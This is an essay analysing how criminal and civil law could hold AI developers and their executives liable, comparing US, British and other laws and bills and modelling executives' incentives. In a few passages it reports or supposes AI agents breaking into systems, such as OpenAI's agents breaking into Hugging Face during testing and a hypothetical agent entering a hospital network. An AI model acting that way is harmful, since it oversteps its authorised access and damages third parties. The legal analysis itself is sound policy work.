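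In 1993 Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, asked why the state should punish employees at all if it already makes the company pay. A company that pays for the harm its staff cause has good reason to discipline them itself. They answered that dismissal is usually the harshest penalty a company can impose, and an employee may lose less from it than he gains by being careless. In that case the state should add its own penalty, but it need not do so if the fear of dismissal already makes people careful. At an AI developer, dismissal is a weak threat to a founder who controls the board, and to a researcher whom a competitor would quickly hire.

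### A launch decision in numbers

All figures in this example are invented. An executive is in charge of a new model. Releasing it now instead of finishing three more months of tests would earn the company an extra $300 million but raise the chance of a serious incident by 20 percentage points. An incident would bring the company a $2 billion fine. She owns 0.1 percent of the shares and will get a $1 million bonus if the model comes out this year.

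Early release gains the company $300 million but costs it $400 million in expected fines, an expected loss of $100 million. Her share of that loss is only $100,000, so with her $1 million bonus she comes out $900,000 ahead. The fine would have to exceed $6.5 billion before her shareholding gave her a reason to wait.

Now suppose the board would dismiss her after an incident, costing her $3 million in future pay. A 20 percent chance of that loss costs her $600,000 on average, so releasing early still leaves her $300,000 ahead. If one incident in four would also end with a court sending her to prison for a year, early release carries a 1 in 20 chance of prison. She will then wait for the tests if she would pay more than $6 million to avoid that year, because a twentieth of $6 million is $300,000.

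| What she faces after an incident | Her average result from releasing early |
|---|---|
| A fine on the company | Gains $900,000 |
| The fine and dismissal | Gains $300,000 |
| The fine, dismissal and a 1 in 4 chance of a year in prison, which she would pay $10 million to avoid | Loses $200,000 |

The result depends heavily on the odds of conviction, and so on how often prosecutors use such a law. If only one incident in 100 led to her conviction, she would go ahead unless she valued a year of freedom at more than $150 million. The size of her reward matters just as much. With a bonus of $20 million and the original odds, that threshold would be $386 million. A small chance of prison is therefore more likely to sway a well-paid manager than a founder who stands to gain billions from the launch.

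A cheaper remedy is for the board to stop paying bonuses for meeting a launch date. But it has a reason to do this only because the $2 billion fine makes early release a bad bet for the company. Under New York's law, where a first violation costs at most $1 million, the shareholders would also want her to release the model early. Personal penalties matter most when the company's penalty is that small, because then nobody inside the company has a financial reason to stop her.

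### How the law reaches a person inside a company

Prosecutors can already charge a manager who personally commits a crime for the company's benefit. They have more trouble charging senior managers who gave no order or who deliberately avoided asking questions. American and British law handle this problem differently.

In the United States, the responsible corporate officer doctrine can make executives criminally liable for violations they didn't know about. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, put its own labels on them and shipped them to customers. After some shipments were found to be adulterated or mislabelled, prosecutors charged both him and the company. The jury acquitted the company and convicted Dotterweich, though prosecutors had not shown that he knew anything was wrong with the drugs. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes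 to four. The majority reasoned that people who buy medicine can't protect themselves, so Congress could put the risk on those who at least have a chance to find out what their company is shipping.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the next year. They wrote to him and he asked his staff to deal with it, but a second inspection in Baltimore still found signs of rodents near the food. Park told the court that he had relied on subordinates he trusted. The prosecution answered that the Philadelphia warning had already shown him that this system didn't work. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975.

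Under the *Park* decision, prosecutors must prove that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They don't have to prove that he knew about it. The officer can offer evidence that he could not have prevented the violation however careful he was, and prosecutors must then disprove this beyond reasonable doubt. A first offence under the food and drug law carries up to a year in prison, and in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives. The law also covers supplements, so this is probably the rule that kept Tsetis awake.

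Courts have applied the doctrine to particular public-welfare laws, and Congress has written it into others, such as the Clean Water Act, whose criminal provisions cover "any responsible corporate officer." Congress has yet to pass a frontier AI law that courts could apply the doctrine to. If it did, the main issue at trial would probably be the powerlessness defence. Krishnan reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail. An executive might cite this to argue that he couldn't have stopped an agent from entering a hospital's network. But Park couldn't watch every warehouse either, and a prosecutor would say that the executive could have chosen not to run the agent.

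Under section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, if a company commits an offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager or similar officer, or because of that officer's neglect, the officer is guilty too and can go to prison for up to two years. Suppose a similar rule covered an AI developer that broke the law by leaving flagged sessions unreviewed. A safety director who agreed to cut the number of reviewers, knowing that flagged sessions would go unreviewed, would have consented. One who read in a report that 29% of flags went unreviewed and said nothing would have connived. One who never opened the report might be guilty of neglect, because reading it was her job.

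Prosecutors have to prove more under Section 37 than under *Park*, because they must show at least neglect. British courts have also read "manager" narrowly. In the early 1990s the Court of Appeal quashed the fire-safety conviction of an assistant general manager at a London bookshop. It held that "manager", in a law worded similarly to Section 37, covered only people with real power over company policy. That reading would put a chief executive at risk, but not most engineers.

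### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy's bill, announced on October 1, 2026, would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to the operators and developers of AI agents. Congress had not passed it by November 9, when the law firm Dickinson Wright reviewed it in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

The standard for operators is harder to interpret. In MeriTalk's account, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway, and a court can't easily decide whether a program did that. Hawley's earlier description more sensibly applied the term to users, who would be liable when they deployed agents recklessly. Any final text should follow that version, because otherwise defendants could spend years arguing over whether a program was reckless.

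To imprison a chief executive under the bill, prosecutors would probably have to prove that he took part in the offence or helped the company commit it. Congress could make this easier by borrowing the Clean Water Act's phrase "responsible corporate officer". Hawley has said his proposal would increase criminal penalties. The existing hacking law allows up to five years in prison for a first offence in which someone deliberately enters a computer without permission and recklessly causes serious damage.

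The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general ask courts to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Dickinson Wright, and wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without guardrails approved by outsiders. Because the suit is civil, Altman could lose money and time but couldn't be sent to prison.

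Criminal penalties don't always apply to individuals. Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously in April, would impose them on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Although a conviction would embarrass the company, its shareholders would pay the fine.

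### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill is closer to Baker's drunk-driving law, because it punishes people for crossing a line whether or not anyone gets hurt. One of its two lines is a permanent ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

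The other is a pause on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would begin immediately and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

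The bill would let the government ban individual employees from the industry for 10 years, in addition to prison terms of up to 20 years (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The company itself could face forced and permanent closure, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

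Sanders and Casar say that 20 years is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law does set a 20-year maximum for taking part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, but that offence requires wilful participation or knowing support, while recklessness would be enough under their bill. It is also easier to identify a nuclear weapon than a model that matches people "across a broad range" of tasks. Experts could disagree about whether models already on sale do so. The computing threshold is clearer. A manager who read an estimate that her training run might pass 10^25 operations, and carried on without checking, would struggle to claim that she didn't know the limit.

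In early September, Sanders's office justified the severity by saying that AI companies had promised to pause if their systems became too hard to control, but had taken no meaningful steps to keep the promise. OpenAI has since told a court that it slowed development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards, though it made this claim while defending itself against a lawsuit.

Tom's Guide reported that the bill was still in committee in early November. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of both bills will probably have to reintroduce them. Wilkins reports growing support for the Sanders–Casar bill among Democrats, who will control the new Congress, but it is unclear whether the party's moderates will back it. President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, could also veto it.

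### Canada, Italy and China

Canada came close to creating a general offence for people who release dangerous AI. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have punished anyone who made a system available while knowing, or being reckless as to whether, it was likely to cause serious harm, if that harm then happened. The offence would not have covered a manager whose reckless release caused no such harm. A company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was more. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

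Italy's Law 132 of 2025 made it a crime to spread deceptive AI-made or AI-altered images, video or voices of a person without their consent, if this causes unjust harm. That offence mostly concerns people who use AI tools. The law also told the government to create, within twelve months of October 2025, a separate offence of failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, selling or professionally using AI. It would cover intentional or negligent failures that create a concrete danger to life, public safety or the security of the state. Prosecutors could therefore act before a disaster, but only once a government decree had put the offence into force.

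China relies more on personal fines, which regulators impose without a criminal trial. Its 2021 data-protection law, which also applies to companies offering AI services, lets regulators fine staff directly responsible for serious violations up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and bar them from senior posts. Under Chinese criminal law, courts can also imprison staff at internet services for up to three years if the service refuses an official order to fix certain security failings and serious consequences follow.

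| Law or bill | Who could face a penalty, and for what | Maximum for a person | Criminal? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Operators who run agents that recklessly cause hacking damage; developers without reasonable safeguards | Depends on the hacking law, which the bill may toughen | Yes, with civil liability too | Pending |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Decision-makers and others who recklessly break the ban or pause | 20 years | Yes | In committee |
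| AI and Data Act (Canada) | Anyone who knowingly or recklessly releases a harmful system, if harm follows | Just under 5 years | Yes | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Law 132/2025 (Italy), deepfakes | Anyone who spreads harmful deceptive AI content without consent | 5 years | Yes | In force |
| Law 132/2025 (Italy), safety measures | Those who intentionally or negligently omit them and create danger | For the decree to set | Yes | Depends on a decree |
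| Data-protection law (China) | Staff directly responsible for serious violations | 1 million yuan and a ban from senior posts | No | In force |

### Blame, caution and people who leave

Opponents say these laws would punish the wrong person. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, compares the Hawley–Murphy proposal to making a car maker pay for losses from a robbery because the robbers drove off in one of its cars. The objection is fair when a criminal uses an ordinary chatbot to write a convincing email, but it doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke in during the company's own testing and no outside criminal was involved.

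RedState also warns of a chilling effect on a technology in which the United States is competing with China. The earlier example suggests that this effect could be stronger on safety reviewers than on executives. Suppose that early release raises the risk of an incident by 1 percentage point instead of 20. The company now gains $280 million on average. The executive's chance of prison falls to 1 in 400, which is equivalent to losing $25,000 at the value she put on her freedom, so she still releases the model. A safety reviewer with no shares and no bonus gains nothing from approving the release. If the law exposed him to the same 1 in 400 chance of prison, he would have a strong incentive to block a launch that was good for almost everyone.

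Lawmakers can reduce this problem by limiting the offence to people with real power over the launch, as the British courts did, and by requiring proof of at least recklessness. A manager who weighed the evidence honestly and got it wrong would then have a defence. Safe harbours like Aguirre's would also help, since a manager could avoid the threat by choosing a safer product.

Another worry is that good people or whole companies would leave. The think tank ITIF (2026) says the Sanders–Casar bill would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs. But those losses would come from the ban on artificial superintelligence, even if the bill had no prison terms. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial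 superintelligence* (2026). Their support doesn't show what thousands of their colleagues would do. Banks that had to name accountable managers offer better evidence on recruitment.

The kind of people who leave may matter more than how many leave. Careful people might refuse a post that carries a risk of prison, leaving it to someone who worries less about risk. A law that clearly punishes only reckless decisions would limit this problem, because careful people would have less to fear from it.

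Whether companies could escape the law by moving abroad depends on what it punishes. If the crime is selling an unapproved model in the United States, a company gains little by moving its headquarters, because it still wants American customers. If the crime is training the model, the company can train it in another country. Sanders and Casar would respond with export controls and with international agreements, which would take years to negotiate.

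### Who really pays

Personal penalties deter less if the company pays them. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets a company cover an officer's legal costs and even criminal fines if he acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe he was breaking the law. An officer like Park, convicted without proof that he intended wrongdoing, might well qualify. British law forbids companies from covering directors' criminal fines. Insurance for directors and officers usually pays for their defence, but excludes deliberate crimes once a court has reached a final judgment.

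Companies also shift responsibility by contract. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can decide which company pays for the damage, but it can't transfer criminal liability from one person to another.

A company can't serve a prison sentence for an executive, but it can make one less likely by paying for the best lawyers. If the lawyers cut the executive's chance of conviction after an incident from one in four to one in ten, she would wait for the tests only if avoiding prison was worth more than $15 million to her, instead of $6 million without them.

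## The case for combining the two

Those lawyers would spend much of the trial arguing about what the executive knew and what a careful manager would have done in her place. Supporters of the combined position want the law to settle part of that argument in advance. If a developer must write down its tests, its thresholds and the names of the people who approve a release, a court can compare what each person did with what the company's own rules required. Without such records, jurors would have to decide what counts as reasonable care in an industry that is only a few years old.

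Required processes also need someone responsible for them. In the earlier audit example, 29 of 100 flagged sessions were not reviewed on time because the company had too few reviewers. If the fine for that is small and nobody in particular is in charge, every manager can leave the hiring to someone else. A manager who is personally accountable for the reviews has a reason to ask for money for more reviewers, and to do so in writing.

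### Who has to prove what

Lawmakers can combine the two tools through certification, named managers or a failure-to-prevent offence. Suppose one of the unread flags concerned an agent that was breaking into a hospital's network, and that patients died.

Under certification, a senior officer signs a statement to the government that the company's controls work. American chief executives and finance chiefs have signed similar statements about their companies' accounts since 2002. To convict the officer, prosecutors typically have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the statement was false and that she knew it. If she had been told by email that 29 flags in 100 went unread, that would probably be enough. If she signed without asking for any figures, she has a good defence, because carelessness doesn't prove she knew the statement was false.

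Under a named-manager rule, the company tells the regulator which senior person is responsible for each area, such as monitoring released models. When something goes wrong there, whether she is penalized depends on whether she took reasonable steps to prevent it. Britain adopted such a rule for bankers in 2013. Managers were originally required to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament removed that requirement in 2016, as the regime was starting, so the regulator now has to prove that they didn't. The usual penalties are fines and bans, without a criminal trial. In the hospital case, the head of monitoring might produce three emails in which she asked for more reviewers. The emails would probably clear her, and they would show who refused.

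A failure-to-prevent offence puts the company on trial. Prosecutors must prove that the specified harm occurred and that the company had the required connection to it. The court convicts unless the company proves it had reasonable procedures. Here, the company would have to persuade a jury that leaving 29% of flags unread was reasonable.

| Design | Who is accused | What the state must prove | What the accused must prove | Who gains if records are missing |
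|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The officer who signed | The statement was false and she knew it | Nothing | The officer |
| Named manager, as in Britain since 2016 | The manager responsible for the area | She didn't take reasonable steps | Nothing, though evidence of her steps helps her | Depends on the case |
| Failure to prevent | The company | The harm happened and the company had the required link to it | Its procedures were reasonable | The prosecutor |

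The last column matters because each design affects which records people keep. An officer who signs certificates is legally safer if nobody sends her bad news. A company that will have to prove it took care needs to keep records, though it will prefer ones that make it look careful.

### Signatures in California, names in New York

The June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a bill better known as SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to send the state a yearly certificate of compliance. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it under penalty of perjury. The certificate also had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, the results of tests for them, and the risk that the company's safety protocol would not be enough.

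Opponents attacked the perjury clause. The industry group Chamber of Progress pointed out in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, and predicted that developers would leave the state. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that this was wrong because perjury in California means wilfully stating something you know to be false, so an officer who honestly underestimated a model would have committed no crime.

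A better argument against the charge, which some people raised, was that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse it. Experts often disagree about what a model can do, and a prosecutor could search a company's messages for one colleague who had told the signing officer she was wrong. The officer would probably win at trial, but only after a year or two as a criminal defendant.

In August 2024, California legislators replaced the bill's perjury clause with civil penalties for false statements, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the amendments addressed the industry's core concerns. Brookings thought the change might make little difference, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often.

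The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* kept the officer's signature and added a requirement that the officer describe how she had checked that the company complied, including which documents she had read and what testing supported her statement. Under the June text, an officer could sign without checking, and the new requirement would have made that visible. But the final text also dropped the June text's criminal penalty for lying, which could include prison. A law with both the required description and the criminal penalty would be much harder to evade than either version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and SB 53, which California enacted a year later, has no officer's certificate.

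An early print of the RAISE Act in the New York Legislature would have required each large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". An outside auditor would have assessed whether the company had given those people enough power to do the job. That check would have made it harder for a company to give someone the title and the blame while somebody else controlled the budget.

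New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement before the legislature passed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill sent to Governor Kathy Hochul still required developers to designate senior personnel, as Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* shows. Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it.

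The New York Legislature's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the earlier text and left the clause out of the new version. A large developer must now describe its "internal governance practices", but it doesn't have to say who is in charge of them. The only employees it must name are three contacts who receive inquiries from officials.

The lost clause was weaker than it sounds, because the bill's fines applied to the developer and the designated people faced no personal penalty. The rewrite also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which probably mattered more to the combined position. Without that ban, even a designated manager would answer mainly for documents and reports, not for the decision to release.

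### A crime of failing to prevent harm

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) is the most developed proposal for a failure-to-prevent offence in AI. Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, starts from the attack on Hugging Face. If people had done what OpenAI's agents did, they would have committed several crimes. American courts hold a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit within their jobs and for its benefit, while English courts look mainly at the conduct of its senior managers. Both approaches require a human with a guilty state of mind. Hugging Face didn't sue, and instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. This made commercial sense for a smaller company, but it meant that no court examined what had gone wrong.

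His model is Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, which Parliament created in 2023 and which took effect in September 2025. Suppose a salesman at a large company lies to a customer to win a contract for his employer. To convict the company, prosecutors must prove that he committed fraud and intended to benefit the company, but not that any director knew. The company escapes conviction if it proves that its fraud-prevention procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances. The company has to prove this because it holds the evidence, but only to the standard of more likely than not, which is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

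In the AI version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a level set by law, and that the accused company developed and deployed the system. The company could then defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Deployment would include use inside the company, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

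The AI offence would be harsher in one respect than the British offence it is modelled on. British prosecutors have to prove that a person committed fraud, including that the person acted dishonestly. A program has no legally recognised state of mind, so Slabe replaces the underlying crime with the harm itself. The prosecution would therefore have less to prove, and more of the trial would depend on the company's defence.

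Much would also depend on the level of harm, for which he gives no figure. If Congress borrowed the state laws' threshold for a catastrophe, the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly fall below it. He wants a criminal court to be able to judge incidents like that one, so he would need a much lower threshold.

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a simpler fix, which is to treat an AI system as the company's employee, so that existing rules on corporate crime would apply to what the system did. Slabe objects that the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. Prosecutors would also have to match a program's behaviour to crimes that require a state of mind. Diamantis would let courts infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, but proving the pattern could take a long and expensive investigation.

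He gives several reasons for prosecuting companies. A conviction condemns the conduct publicly, whereas damages only move money from one party to another. A court can order a convicted company to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and supervise its safety programme. Shareholders also lose money, and officers' careers suffer. He does not argue directly against prosecuting officers, and in Australia he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences under which officers could face up to 25 years in prison.

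His offence therefore combines required care with corporate punishment but omits personal liability, the other part of the combined position. Coffee's objection still applies, since the executive in the earlier launch example came out $900,000 ahead when only the company faced a fine. A lawmaker could fill the gap by adding a clause like Section 37 of Britain's workplace safety law. Britain's fraud offence has no such clause.

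Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, under which the company would have no defence. American courts have mostly confined it to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would also weaken the message of a conviction. Strict liability would discourage useful work too. Society loses little by deterring some transport of nuclear waste, which has one purpose, but AI has a great many uses. He would accept strict liability for simple breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit.

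The argument about useful work is the weakest of these, since it assumes that developers can predict what a jury will call reasonable. If they can't, a careful company may hold back almost as much as it would with no defence.

American defendants would probably also challenge the reversed burden. The Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime, but in 1977 the Supreme Court let New York require a murder defendant to prove his defence of extreme emotional disturbance. Congress could rely on that case. But Slabe himself calls the offence negligence "in substance", and defence lawyers would quote him to argue that carelessness is an element the prosecution must prove.

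### Rewarding companies that look for trouble

In a 1997 article on corporate misconduct, the law professors Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman warned that punishing a company for every offence by its staff can discourage it from looking for them. Monitoring prevents some offences, but it also produces evidence used to convict the company of others.

A hypothetical AI developer illustrates the problem. Without monitoring, its agents cause ten serious incidents a year, and prosecutors learn of one. Monitoring cuts the number of incidents to six but also creates records, so prosecutors learn of three even if the company tries to hide all six.

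| What the developer does | Incidents | Incidents punished | Yearly cost if every fine is $100 million | Yearly cost if the fine is $10 million for incidents it finds and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't monitor | 10 | 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Monitors and hides what it finds | 6 | 3 | $300 million | $300 million |
| Monitors and reports everything | 6 | 6 | $600 million | $60 million |

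Under a flat fine, the developer's best choice is not to monitor, even though monitoring would prevent four incidents a year. The reduced fine makes monitoring and reporting its best choice if monitoring costs less than $40 million.

Arlen and Kraakman favoured mixed systems of this kind, with a heavy penalty for companies that fail to police themselves and a lighter one for those that do. The lighter penalty shouldn't be zero. A fine of $10 million an incident still gives the developer a reason to prevent the remaining six, perhaps by releasing its agents more slowly. If reporting wiped out the fine, that reason would disappear. American federal sentencing guidelines have used a rough version of the idea since 1991. They lower the fine for a convicted company that had an effective compliance programme, and lower it further if the company promptly reported the offence.

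Under a pure failure-to-prevent offence, a company either proves its defence and pays nothing or fails and faces the full penalty. The defence depends on the care the company took before the harm, so the company gets no credit for being honest afterwards. A developer that discovers its agent has corrupted a customer's records without the customer noticing may therefore decide to say nothing. Lawmakers could deny the defence to any company that hid an incident and reduce the penalty for one that reported it.

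Britain's 2010 Bribery Act makes it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery. At Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, a new chief executive discovered that a colleague had been paying bribes to win contracts. Skansen reported the bribes to the police, but prosecutors charged the company anyway. In 2018 a jury rejected its defence that its procedures had been adequate. The judge imposed no punishment because Skansen had no assets left, but a larger company might conclude from the case that Skansen should have kept quiet.

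### A shield for plans, or no shield at all

Under a failure-to-prevent offence, a company risks conviction unless it can show that it took care. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), took the opposite approach. As Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, the bill would have protected a developer that published a safety protocol from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer would have lost this protection only by causing the harm intentionally or recklessly, by failing to publish its protocol and a report on the model, or by not following the protocol before release.

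The bill required little in return. The protocol could be a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards. The duty to follow it ended at release, so a developer that published a good monitoring plan but then hired too few reviewers would have kept its protection unless a court found that reckless. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's rules or by letting a federal agency test its models.

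Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's head of state government relations called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on stricter bills, called it "pretty indefensible". Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

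In the earlier example of a $500 billion disaster, the developer's own average loss was $500 million. With the shield, the developer could avoid nearly all of that loss by publishing a short document, which is a far stronger incentive to write a protocol than New York's $1 million fine. But the $1 billion precaution in that example would then save the developer nothing, unless a court was likely to find that skipping it was reckless.

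The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for states to copy, would make frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm that their models cause, regardless of how careful they were or what paperwork they had completed. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted on its own or against its design. Catastrophic harm would include 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage could be added up over twelve months, so a series of small accidents could qualify. Businesses and customers that merely use a model would be exempt, and a developer couldn't pass its liability on to them by contract.

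This liability is civil, so nobody would go to prison. But the definition of a developer appears wide enough to include a person who controls the company and has day-to-day authority over training or release. A founder who runs the laboratory could then owe damages personally, while a passive investor or an ordinary board member would not.

Because the bill allows no defence based on care, a company can't avoid liability by producing extensive records of its precautions. But the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so it doesn't solve Shavell's problem of the company that can't pay. It also doesn't reduce liability for developers that report harm. That matters little when a hundred people die in one explosion, but it could matter a great deal when the deaths are scattered over a year and only the developer's logs show that they are connected.

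The two kinds of law could work side by side. Slabe sympathises with Weil's proposal for strict civil liability. In Arlen and Kraakman's terms, the damages would be the lighter penalty that even a careful company pays, and a criminal conviction would be the heavier one for companies that can't show they were careful.

### The file and the facts

A company defending its procedures has written most of the evidence about them. It can choose tests it expects its model to pass, hire consultants who approve of its methods, and settle its hardest arguments in unrecorded conversations. Slabe says a responsible laboratory would have little to worry about, but the same could be true of an irresponsible one with a good compliance department. Because there are only a few frontier developers, each could also point to the others to show what was normal, so if none of them tested for a danger, leaving it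 untested would look reasonable.

Legislators can tell courts not to treat a good safety protocol as proof of reasonable care. The final text from the California Legislature listed four factors as "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A developer with the best protocol in the industry could still have lost, much as the tugboat owner did in 1932.

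British bribery cases suggest that documents alone don't guarantee safety from prosecution. Airbus had written anti-bribery policies, but in 2020 it agreed to pay British authorities €991 million to settle charges of failing to prevent bribery. The judge who approved the settlement found that people had easily bypassed the policies. Skansen's defence also failed, but the company had so little documentation that its case doesn't show how a jury would treat an impressive set of documents. These cases also leave out any companies that prosecutors decided not to charge because of their documents. If documents do protect companies, they probably do so at that stage, where the public can't see it.

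Jurors know what a bribe is and can tell whether managers ignored an obvious one. AI safeguards have no agreed standard, so a trial over them could turn into a contest between expert witnesses. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the developer would lose because it would have the burden of proof. This reversed burden offsets some of the advantage the developer gets from controlling the records. But a careful developer could also be convicted if it had done everything its engineers could think of and couldn't prove that this was reasonable.

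Slabe expects few convictions and doesn't mind, because he wants the offence to change how the industry behaves. That could work if executives overestimate their chance of being convicted, or fear a public trial whatever the verdict. Otherwise, the expected penalty is small because convictions are rare, and companies will learn how much paperwork is enough to avoid conviction.

Lawmakers could base the defence less on documents and more on results that an outsider measured before the harm. The hospital case would then depend on the auditor's sample, in which staff had read 71 of 100 flags, and on what the company did in the weeks after it received that number.

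## Do required processes make firms safer?

Auditors can check whether staff follow a rule, but to learn whether the rule protects anyone, researchers have to compare firms that must follow it with similar firms that are exempt. They have done this for rules on toxic chemicals, fruit juice, air pollution and workplace injuries, but not yet for rules on AI.

### Planning rules that seem to have worked

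In the 1990s, 14 US states passed laws that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws didn't limit pollution or prescribe equipment. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in these states with factories in states that had no such laws, using several years of records from just over 31,000 factories. Releases of toxic chemicals fell further at the factories that had to plan, and those factories were also more likely to change their production to create less waste.

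In a 2010 summary of the study, Coglianese put the extra fall at nearly 30 percent and noted that it faded after about six years. Perhaps plants find the cheapest reductions the first time they look. If AI developers are similar, their first safety framework will do more good than later ones.

Bennear's figures came from a federal register in which plants report their own releases. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount, which can exaggerate progress. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent a year and releases 2,000 pounds. If it cuts its use to 24,000 pounds, it drops below the 25,000-pound threshold and stops reporting, so its recorded releases fall to zero. Its real releases may have fallen by only about 150 pounds. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that thresholds could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Another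 study of such plans, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, adds that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

The evidence on juice comes closer to a count of the people harmed. In 1996 apple juice containing a dangerous strain of E. coli killed a child and made dozens of people ill. The producer pleaded guilty to breaking food safety laws and agreed to a record $1.5 million fine, according to Buzby and Crutchfield, two economists at the US Department of Agriculture. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then proposed that juice makers adopt the kind of hazard plan that sausage plants use. FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001) required these plans. Large processors had to comply by January 2002, small ones by January 2003 and very small ones by January 2004,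 according to the trade magazine Food Engineering.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, studied official records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They used difference-in-differences, which here means taking the change in juice illnesses and subtracting the change in a comparison group that the rule didn't cover. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice illnesses a year, and judged that its benefits compared well with its costs.

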